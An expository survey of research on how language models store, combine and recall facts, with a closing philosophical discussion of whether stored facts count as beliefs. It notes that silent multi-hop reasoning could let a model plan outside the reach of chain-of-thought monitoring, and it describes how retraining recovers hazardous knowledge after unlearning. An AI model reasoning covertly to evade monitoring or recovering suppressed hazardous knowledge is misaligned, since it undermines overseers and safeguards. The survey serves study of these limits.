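Looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, also make it possible to separate the effect of the bridge entity's form from the effect of layer order. Every fact is available again in the second pass, so layer order can't be the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that such a network still answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then gave the second pass the bridge as a token embedding, the form in which a written word enters a model. Two of their three variants then answered these questions almost perfectly, but only when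 trained to predict the answer alone. When they trained the networks to predict every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell.

### How well recent models do

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether commercial models could combine facts that texts are unlikely to mention together. One two-hop question, which requires combining two facts, asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and about a third of the three-hop ones. The much older GPT-4 correctly answered about 10 per cent of the two-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

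*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range in open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. The study used chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. It compared performance when the model had to recall the facts from its weights with performance when the prompt stated them under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains.

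| Hops | Facts in the prompt only | Facts in the weights only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% for Kimi | 12% or less |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

When the prompt used the real names, the models could draw on both the prompt and their weights, and they still answered 36 to 71 per cent of the six-hop questions. The researchers removed chains with an obvious shortcut by checking the database Wikidata for direct links. Ordinary texts can connect facts that Wikidata doesn't, so the scores for facts in the weights may still include some memorised answers.

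Models combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt, but they can still fail. When the same researchers described a random network of 50 to 60 points in the prompt, the three models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion weights from scratch and gave them seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. No model reliably beat guessing (33 per cent). The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing after 500 tokens of unrelated text. How well models combine facts in the prompt therefore also depends on their size and training.

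### What writing the steps changes

If a model writes "John Lennon" before it answers, the next forward pass starts with the embedding for Lennon, so the model can use facts about him stored in any layer. The bridge is also now in the form that the model usually receives as input. This removes both obstacles, which explains how Balesni's models could combine facts when they wrote out the steps but not when they answered directly.

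A theoretical result shows how the cost of silent reasoning grows. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) considers a one-layer network that has to follow k hops through R kinds of relation among N entities. Without written steps, one solution needs activation vectors whose length grows in proportion to

Rᵏ · log N

With written steps, the length grows only as

R · log N + k

With ten relations, going from two hops to three multiplies the required length by ten in one case and adds about one in the other. Without written steps, the network can instead use a very wide feed-forward block, whose width grows as N times R. Real models have many layers, so these formulas don't predict their scores, but tests of real models also suggest that written steps help. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports large gains from written reasoning in three models on mathematics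 benchmarks that need many steps in sequence.

Balesni and colleagues were interested in this gap because it matters for safety. If models could combine facts only in writing, people could watch for dangerous plans by reading the text. Latent two-hop reasoning shows that models can combine at least some facts without writing out the steps. Questions about spouses and birthplaces are a poor test of whether a model could plan silently, because many of the facts needed for such a plan would be in the prompt rather than stored in the weights.

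### An unstated fact from scattered data

Models can sometimes infer a fact from clues spread across many training documents, which looks harder than answering a two-hop question. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on documents that gave only the distances between various known cities and an unnamed city, identified by a code number. No single document revealed which city it was. The models could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without written reasoning or any of the documents in the prompt. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

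A model that can work out from scattered distances that a city is Paris may still be unable to work out where Russ's wife was born, because the inference about Paris may take place during training and not in the forward pass. Every document about the code number adjusts the same few associations, and the adjustment that fits all the distances at once is to make the code number produce activations like those for Paris. The model's existing facts about Paris then apply to it without any further step. Shi's training method does this deliberately when it makes the activations for a description of a country resemble those for Japan. This doesn't happen with Russ and Hay, since a model can predict every training sentence about them without combining the two facts.

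The experiments indicate that whether a model can combine two stored facts depends on the pair as well as on each fact alone. Stored facts are not only separate associations, since Llama got from Nadia to Odersky. But they are not open to inference in general, since GPT-4o could not say where Russ's wife was born without writing her name first. The model can use two facts together in one forward pass if it works out the bridge between them early enough, in a form to which the weights holding the other fact respond. The same fact can therefore serve as a premise in one combination and fail in another. For example, a model might be able to use a fact about Lennon's marriage with "John Lennon" but not with "the performer of Imagine".

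## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can also fail on a question that needs only one fact, asked in the usual direction. Its weights may not store the fact, or they may store it but the forward pass fails to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

| Condition of the fact | How researchers test for it | How the test can mislead |
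|---|---|---|
| Absent from the weights | Every attempt to recover it fails | The attempts were too weak |
| Recoverable only by further training or a probe | Retrain the model on other facts, or see whether a probe picks out the right answer | The training or the probe supplies the fact, or a way of guessing it |
| Recalled only with a helpful prompt or written reasoning | Ask again with the source passage, or let the model reason first | The model works the answer out from the help |
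| Recalled on a plain question | Ask in several wordings, without help | The model guesses well |

A failed attempt to recover a fact from a model doesn't directly show that the fact is absent, because another method might still recover it. Other tests can appear to find a fact that the model never stored, and the best safeguard is to run them on facts that the model can't have learned.

### Right answers that a model never gives

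In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights store more facts than they output. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another model mark them as right or wrong. For 64 per cent of questions the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it.

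They then gave every answer on the list a score and measured knowledge of the fact as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K depends on where the scores come from. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to produce the answer, or to call the answer correct when asked to check it. The others came from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and answer together.

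One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's list had six different answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
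| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. Random scores would do the same about once in 15 tries, so a perfect K on one short list means little. But the probe's average K was higher than any output-based score's for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

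In 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings may be due to chance, in cases where the model gave few different wrong answers. The model's default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time, and choosing the sampled answer the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the right answer had always been among the samples.

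The probe can't have learned the answers in training, because the researchers trained it on different facts. However, it might have learned to detect something easier than correctness. This could have been plausibility if the wrong answers in its training data had been implausible, or the model's ignorance if they had come from questions the model couldn't answer. The researchers therefore used questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model produced when sampled more randomly. They did not test whether the other kinds of training data would have misled the probe.

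Another limit is that the probe reads activations from a text that already contains the candidate answer. Reading "Volvo Buses" may help the model recall what that company makes, just as a list of answers helps with reversed questions. So the study shows that the activations can mark the right answer once someone supplies it, but not that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in Gemma's activations when Gemma answered "BMW".

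### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models to find how often a wrong answer is due to a missing fact. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, that stopped just before the answer, and asked it to finish the statement or answer a question. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights. They didn't let the models write out reasoning on these tasks, since a model that reasons might infer the answer from other facts. They counted a fact as known only if the model also answered four questions without the passage, two in each direction.

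GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Such models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Model size mainly affected how many facts were encoded. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model (1 billion weights) had encoded 15 per cent of the facts and the largest (27 billion) had encoded 77 per cent. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled without reasoning also grew, to as much as 40 per cent.

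Researchers had often attributed models' errors about obscure subjects to a lack of room for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table gives percentages for Gemini 3 Pro without written reasoning.

| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled, of those encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Most visited pages | 99.5 | 84.6 |
| Least visited pages | 94.5 | 63.3 |

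By these definitions, most of the errors about obscure subjects were therefore failures of recall. But the definitions make a gap between encoded and known facts likely, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, and as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If the model has learned an association in only one direction, the fact counts as a failure of recall, although the reverse may be a separate association that the weights never stored. This can't explain all the recall failures, because GPT-5 also failed about 17 per cent of the direct questions about facts it had encoded.

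The encoding test can also overstate how much a model has encoded. The model may be able to guess an answer from a hundred words of context, though the researchers tried to exclude such facts. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so models may have encoded a smaller share of facts from other sources.

### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

In models trained to reason in writing, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be encoded but not known, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded. This difference would be harder to explain if reasoning mainly helped models to guess or infer, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

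Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied what written reasoning does by switching it on and off in the same models, so the weights stayed the same. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once in many attempts. About 90 per cent of the questions need only one fact, and reasoning helped the models no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones.

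Reasoning can improve recall through its length, regardless of what it states. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, which has simpler wording. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. In one example, the model wrongly gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but gave the correct year, 2018, after a long stretch of filler.

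The filler contains no information about Pennington, but the model runs a forward pass for every token of it. Attention at later positions can draw on the results of these passes, so the model gets more chances to retrieve facts stored in its weights. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

Real reasoning still did better than filler when the model had many attempts, so the content of the reasoning matters too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model mentioned while reasoning, removed only those that linked the answer to the question, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These lists helped more than filler of similar length, an effect the researchers call factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model at first named a wrong king, but it answered correctly once it had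 its own list of the other kings. The answer could still appear elsewhere in a list, where it might work like an option in a multiple-choice test.

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in its own earlier reasoning separately. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of the final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4 and 26.4 per cent. Hard questions probably cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

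A model's default way of reasoning may also leave facts unrecalled. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia with and without an instruction to think step by step. The results suggested that such models don't reason in the way that best helps recall unless prompted to, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can teach them to do so. A stored fact can therefore go from unrecalled to recalled when the prompt changes or when training improves how the model recalls facts, even if nobody teaches the model that fact again.

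### Facts that survive unlearning

When developers want to remove a fact from a model, it matters whether the fact is erased or still stored but not recalled. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. If the model merely stops giving the answer, an attacker may be able to recover it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let θ be the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

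I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about the other. In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would show no systematic difference.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They split a set of unlearned facts in two, retrain the model on one part, and test it on the other. The facts are independent, so learning some of them shouldn't help the model guess the rest.

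The matrix in which the vectors for France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo are at right angles shows why this can work. Suppose someone tries to erase both capitals by adding a step that reverses the sign of every output, so that France scores −1 for Paris. Retraining on Japan alone would undo that step, and France would score 1 for Paris again. If they had instead set both countries' columns to zero, retraining on Japan would restore Tokyo but not Paris.

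Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, with facts about the dates of historical events, school and university subjects, and hazardous topics. They tried three unlearning methods, which raise the model's error on the facts, disturb its activations when it reads about them, or train it on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others with multiple-choice questions. It regained at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, as long as unlearning had done little damage to its other knowledge. A model that had lost the facts would still answer some questions correctly by guessing. If the original model scored 80 per cent, guessing among four options would produce a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31 per cent, which is far below the rates that Deeb and Roger found.

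To check that retraining wasn't teaching the missing facts, the researchers invented people with random birthdays. They retrained a model on some of these birthdays, none of which it had seen before, and its accuracy on the others was at most 31.2 per cent, not much better than guessing. This control covers only the birthdays, and the historical dates may be slightly easier to guess from one another.

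To control where the facts were stored, they also taught a model the birthdays while only the first half of its layers could change, then applied unlearning while only the second half could change. Unlearning therefore could not have removed what the first half had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83 per cent.

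Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence, because the fact may still be stored. In the toy matrix, someone could reverse the signs in each country's column separately. Retraining on Japan would then repair only Japan's column, but the −1 in France's column would still show which city belongs to France. Deeb and Roger similarly warn about methods that hide each fact in a different part of a network.

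Probes may do worse than retraining at finding these facts. When unlearning had disturbed a model's activations, probes did not read out the facts accurately, though cleverly worded prompts could still extract them. The facts remained in the weights, but the activations did not represent them in a form the probes could use.

Birthdays that the model learned in extra training after its main training were harder to recover. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy, about what guessing would achieve if the model had originally known nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests that add facts to a model and then unlearn them make unlearning look more effective than it is for ordinary knowledge, and implanted false facts may also be stored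 only shallowly.

*K-Bench* (2026), a test of thirteen unlearning methods, reports that methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what knowledge it retains. Other methods leave the weights alone and alter the prompt, the reasoning or the activations each time the model runs. They avoid damaging the model's general abilities but may suppress the answer without removing the underlying representation.

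### Recognising a name without recalling the fact

A model could avoid many errors if it could tell in advance that it won't recall a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two details about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the names in between. These labels are rough, because a model can guess details or fail to recall ones it has stored.

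The researchers found directions in the middle layers that were active at the end of known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and others that were active at the end of unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same directions were active across all four kinds of name. The researchers found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

Changing these signals changed what the models did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the 2-billion-weight Gemma, it declined to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" direction for an invented player, Wilson Brown, the model made up details instead of declining. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

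The signals also affect recall. In these models, as in those studied by Geva's group, attention heads in later layers collect details from the end of the name. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, these heads paid less attention to the name, even if it was a known one. The weights had not changed, so the details about the famous player were still stored. A model can therefore fail to recall a stored fact because of its activations in one forward pass.

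*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how parts of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another, and describes a related mechanism. Circuits that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones help determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the model declines by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but began to make up an answer when Anthropic's researchers added signals of familiarity to its activations.

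This suggests how a model can go wrong without anyone tampering with it. Suppose that it has often read the name of a minor politician, but never where she was born. The signal responds to the familiar name, not to whether the model knows her birthplace, so it suppresses the default refusal and the model produces a likely town. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that such misfires can cause hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The same error could occur if the weights did hold the birthplace but recall failed, so the error alone doesn't show whether the fact is stored.

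Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal more specific to the question being asked. They compared activations just before the models' right and wrong answers and found a direction associated with phrases such as "under investigation" and "not disclosed". Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, this direction is more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, which would be 50 per cent, but too weak to show reliably whether a given answer is wrong.

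### The tip of the tongue

People are sometimes sure that they know a word but can't produce it. The psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill studied this state in 1966 by reading people definitions of rare words, such as "sextant". Those who felt that the word was on the tip of their tongue could often retrieve part of it, such as its first letter or number of syllables.

*Inside-Out* and Calderon and colleagues both compare a model's failure to state a fact it has stored with the tip-of-the-tongue state in people. The two are most alike in what helps. A person may find the word after waiting, thinking of related things, or seeing it in a list. Gemini recalled more facts after meaningless filler or after listing related facts. Like other models, it could also often recognise an answer that it couldn't produce. Calderon and colleagues also mention the "feeling of knowing", in which people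 predict that they would recognise an answer they can't recall.

The comparison is weaker on the feeling itself, because a model may have a warning in its activations and not report it. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue is aware that recall has failed, and will usually say so instead of confidently offering another word. Even if they give a wrong name, they can say that they doubt it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew a certain player, film, song or city, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Its activations contained an "unknown" signal, and strengthening this signal made "yes" less likely, but by default it was too weak to make the answers accurate. Gemma's answer "BMW" also gave the user no hint that another answer would have scored higher on a probe.

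## Whether a fact in the weights is a belief

Suppose a model always names the capital of France correctly, however people word the question. Between questions it computes nothing, and the fact remains only in its weights. A person who is asleep or thinking about something else is in a similar position, and we would still say they believe Paris is the capital. Whether we should say the same of the model depends on what belief requires.

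### The argument that the model believes it

A dispositionalist can argue as follows:

1. To believe something is to have a stable disposition to act and reason as if it were true.
2. The model has such a disposition concerning the capital of France.
3. The weights give the model this disposition, and they stay the same between questions.
4. So the model believes that Paris is the capital of France even when nobody is asking.

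The conclusion attributes the belief to the model, not to the weights. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile because of the bonds between its atoms, but the bonds aren't fragile. A dispositionalist can therefore agree with Ramsey that the weights represent nothing and still accept the conclusion.

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of premise 1 in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002). On his account, someone believes a proposition to the extent that they have the dispositions people associate with believing it, whatever their inner workings. These include dispositions to feel certain things as well as to do, say and conclude certain things. A model may feel nothing, in which case it can have only some of these dispositions, but the account allows for partial matches. In "In-Between Believing" (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that when someone is gradually forgetting a name, there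 need be no yes-or-no answer to whether they still have the belief. Facts that a model recalls only with a hint look like similar cases.

Another objection to premise 1 is that two systems can have the same dispositions but be very different inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no intelligence. His example is a problem for a theory that considers only behaviour, but it doesn't describe language models well. No file of weights could hold a reply to every conversation, so a model has to produce most of its replies from facts and patterns it reuses.

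### Whether the disposition is stable enough

Premise 2 seems true for the capital of France but is doubtful for much else. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol et al., 2026) reports that some recent models are more stable than older ones, but that they too eventually give up key commitments under pressure in conversation.

A dispositionalist can reply that a disposition appears only in suitable conditions. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it survives a fall. Repeated challenges can make a model change its answer, but they don't change its weights, and it will start from its original answer again in a new conversation. But believers should change their minds because of evidence, not because someone keeps repeating a denial. If a model responds to insistence as it would to evidence, it doesn't quite have the disposition that premise 1 requires.

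A model's words and actions can also differ. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with graded attributes, then compared the attribute that a model said had mattered most with what had driven its choices. The choices were systematic but only partly matched the stated reasons. If a model consistently picks the cheaper of two flats while saying that it cares most about size, it has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that size matters most but lacks others, so Schwitzgebel could call it an in-between case.

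*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, to measure whether a model's choices are consistent with one another without also measuring its knowledge. Consistency did not improve with model size alone. It improved when models received further training on code and mathematics, but these models also made more logical errors.

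Another study, *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same question many times in sequence. An ideal reasoner's estimate shouldn't shift in a predictable direction without new evidence. The models' estimates drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions. Some of the stability that premise 2 requires may therefore come from the model's earlier answers in the text rather than the weights.

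Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the separate problem that a steady disposition might not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and reason accordingly throughout the trial without believing it. Belief normally responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe the model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse for this, and that research on models' beliefs should begin with behaviour in many settings.

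Premise 3 needs amending because the same weights give a model many sets of dispositions. If a user asks for a speech by a medieval astronomer, the model will write that the Sun goes round the Earth. We don't treat an actor's lines as evidence of the actor's beliefs, but we can compare them with how the actor behaves offstage. For a model, the nearest equivalent is how it behaves as the assistant its developers trained it to be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it. On that view, the belief is grounded partly in the weights and partly in the software that runs them and any standing instructions in the prompt.

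### A library or a librarian

A source that gives the correct answer every time might still not believe it. A library, for example, passes on what people have written without having an opinion about it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a cultural technology, as libraries are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and then look for its limits.

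An obvious objection to comparing language models to libraries is that libraries don't write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can still get its meaning from human texts, provided that its words come from those texts and the model is sensitive to what makes human sentences intelligible. They find it harder to explain how a model can invent a name. If a model starts calling Robespierre "Marion Starlight", the name can't get that reference from the training data, where nobody uses it for him. According to a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something, and libraries don't have intentions.

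This argument supports attributing beliefs about the current conversation more directly than it supports attributing standing beliefs, because the link between the new name and Robespierre exists only in the text and the activations, not in the weights. The argument could support standing beliefs indirectly if the model's intention to refer to Robespierre depends on what its weights store about him.

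Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can solve the problem easily. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to apply. It doesn't have to identify anything inside the system that corresponds to a belief. For example, if a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing the model believes what it read about Lu, but nobody can do so by working through the weights. Inconsistent answers count against the hypothesis, but Lederman and Mahowald tolerate some, just as we still attribute beliefs to people who shiver or misspeak.

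We can apply the same criteria to single stored facts. If GPT-4o believed that Russ was married to Hay, we would expect it to name Hay as his spouse and to use her when asked where his spouse was born. It named Hay but failed the birthplace question when it answered without written steps. The more modest hypothesis that it has a link from "Russ" to "Hay" predicts both results and is just as easy to apply. For the capital of France, the belief hypothesis is simpler, because the modest one would have to posit a separate link for every use a model makes of the fact. Lederman and Mahowald apply the criteria to a model's behaviour as a whole, but an interpretationist could reach different verdicts about different facts. Lederman and Mahowald don't conclude that models have beliefs, and they have some sympathy with the view that the invented names mean nothing.

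### The argument that the model does not believe it yet

A representationalist can argue:

1. To believe something, a system must have an internal state that has this content and plays the role of a belief.
2. A fact in the weights is not such a state. The weights only help to produce one when the model recalls the fact.
3. So between questions the model doesn't believe that Paris is the capital of France, although it is ready to form the belief.

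This conclusion puts stored facts in Audi's category of dispositions to believe. It fits Chalmers's suggestion that occurrent attitudes are in the activations, but not his suggestion that lasting attitudes are in the weights.

Goldstein and Levinstein come close to this position. They argue that a language model's activations represent the world, and they distinguish activations from the weights, which encode what the model has learned. They draw five conditions from different theories of representation. A representation must carry information, affect what the system does, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from something like natural selection. They think activations meet all five. But they hold that a believer also needs robust dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for these inconclusive, so they don't claim that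 even the activations are beliefs.

Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions also apply to weights. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped reduce the model's error in training. Training selects the weights directly and the activations only through the weights. If selection gives a state its content, we have at least as much reason to attribute content to weights as to activations.

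In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define beliefs as representations that emerge in a model's activations in response to an input, while the weights hold prior knowledge. In one of their prompts, the user cites the BBC for the claim that New York is France's capital and then asks what the capital is. They let the models reason before answering. To measure how strongly each city was represented, they had the model describe its own activation vectors, as Biran and colleagues had done, and counted how often the city appeared in the descriptions. The dominant city tended to be the final answer, and strengthening the representation of an answer the researchers had chosen made the model give it in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases.

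The experiment is good evidence that these representations guide the answer, but it doesn't show that each one is a belief. Someone who reads the sentence about the BBC has New York in mind without believing, even slightly, that it is the capital of France. The definition also isn't an argument against standing beliefs, since Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that training could be seen as forming beliefs, but choose to study what happens within a single context.

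The strongest objection to premise 2 of the representationalist's argument is that it may also rule out many human beliefs. Human memories depend largely on the connections between neurons, and many memories probably share the same connections. If a fact stored this way is not a belief, a sleeping person may believe very little. A representationalist could accept that conclusion, or hypothesize that human memory keeps its contents more separate than a network does. Ramsey, Stich and Garon said that if human memory worked like their network, people would have no beliefs of the everyday kind.

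### What carrying information leaves out

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that the weights hold knowledge but not beliefs. Most philosophers, however, regard knowledge as a kind of belief, so a model that knows the capital of France should also have a belief about it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reply that we may learn from a model without the model knowing anything, just as we can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, or which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows these things.

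Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make any of these states a belief. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is defective to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. In a model trained only to predict text, a state is defective when it leads to bad predictions. If most texts say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that makes the model repeat this leads to good predictions, so it is not defective even though the claim is false. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that a model with no further training generally has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately.

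They think that further training can change this. Developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people rate answers higher for being truthful, the model's states can acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs. Training on texts chosen because they are true, or connecting the model to a camera, might do the same. They admit that raters can reward only what the raters themselves think is true.

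A model presumably learned the capital of France from ordinary text, and later training that rewards truthful answers may barely change the weights that store the fact. On this view, those weights could hold a belief after the later training but not before. This is odd but not absurd, since a stone becomes a doorstop when someone uses it to hold a door open. If the view is right, nobody could tell whether a stored fact is a belief by examining the weights that store it.

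Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a reason to doubt that the training goal matters so much. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than true belief, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that the model's states would still be faultless whenever a falsehood predicted text better. But if we judged human beliefs by what natural selection rewarded, a false belief that helped someone have more children would be faultless too.

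Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition p:

credence in p = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that the model assents when asked whether p, and D is the probability that it dissents. If a model answers "yes" or something equivalent with probability 0.6, answers "no" with probability 0.2, and avoids the question with probability 0.2, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

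This measure gives a credence for anything we can ask about, including whether Ronald McDonald was president, so it can't distinguish beliefs the model already has from those it would form only when asked. The question also contains the answer, which can make recall easier or make the model more likely to agree. In a similar test, Gemma gave a very high probability that "Volvo Buses" was a correct answer to the question about the B58 bus, and also that "BMW" was. If those probabilities are credences, Gemma was almost certain of two incompatible answers.

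### Four standards for activations and weights

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief. They look for an internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false, because a model's behaviour provides less evidence than a person's. For example, offering a model a bet can't reveal how confident it is, since it can't collect the winnings.

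*Accuracy* requires the mark for truth to be correct where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. *Coherence* requires the mark to be consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" is marked true, "the dog is to the left of the cup" should be too. *Uniformity* requires the same mark to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the mark to affect what the model writes. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. No standard is enough by itself, since a mark for "most Westerners believe this" could be coherent and fairly accurate without being a mark for truth.

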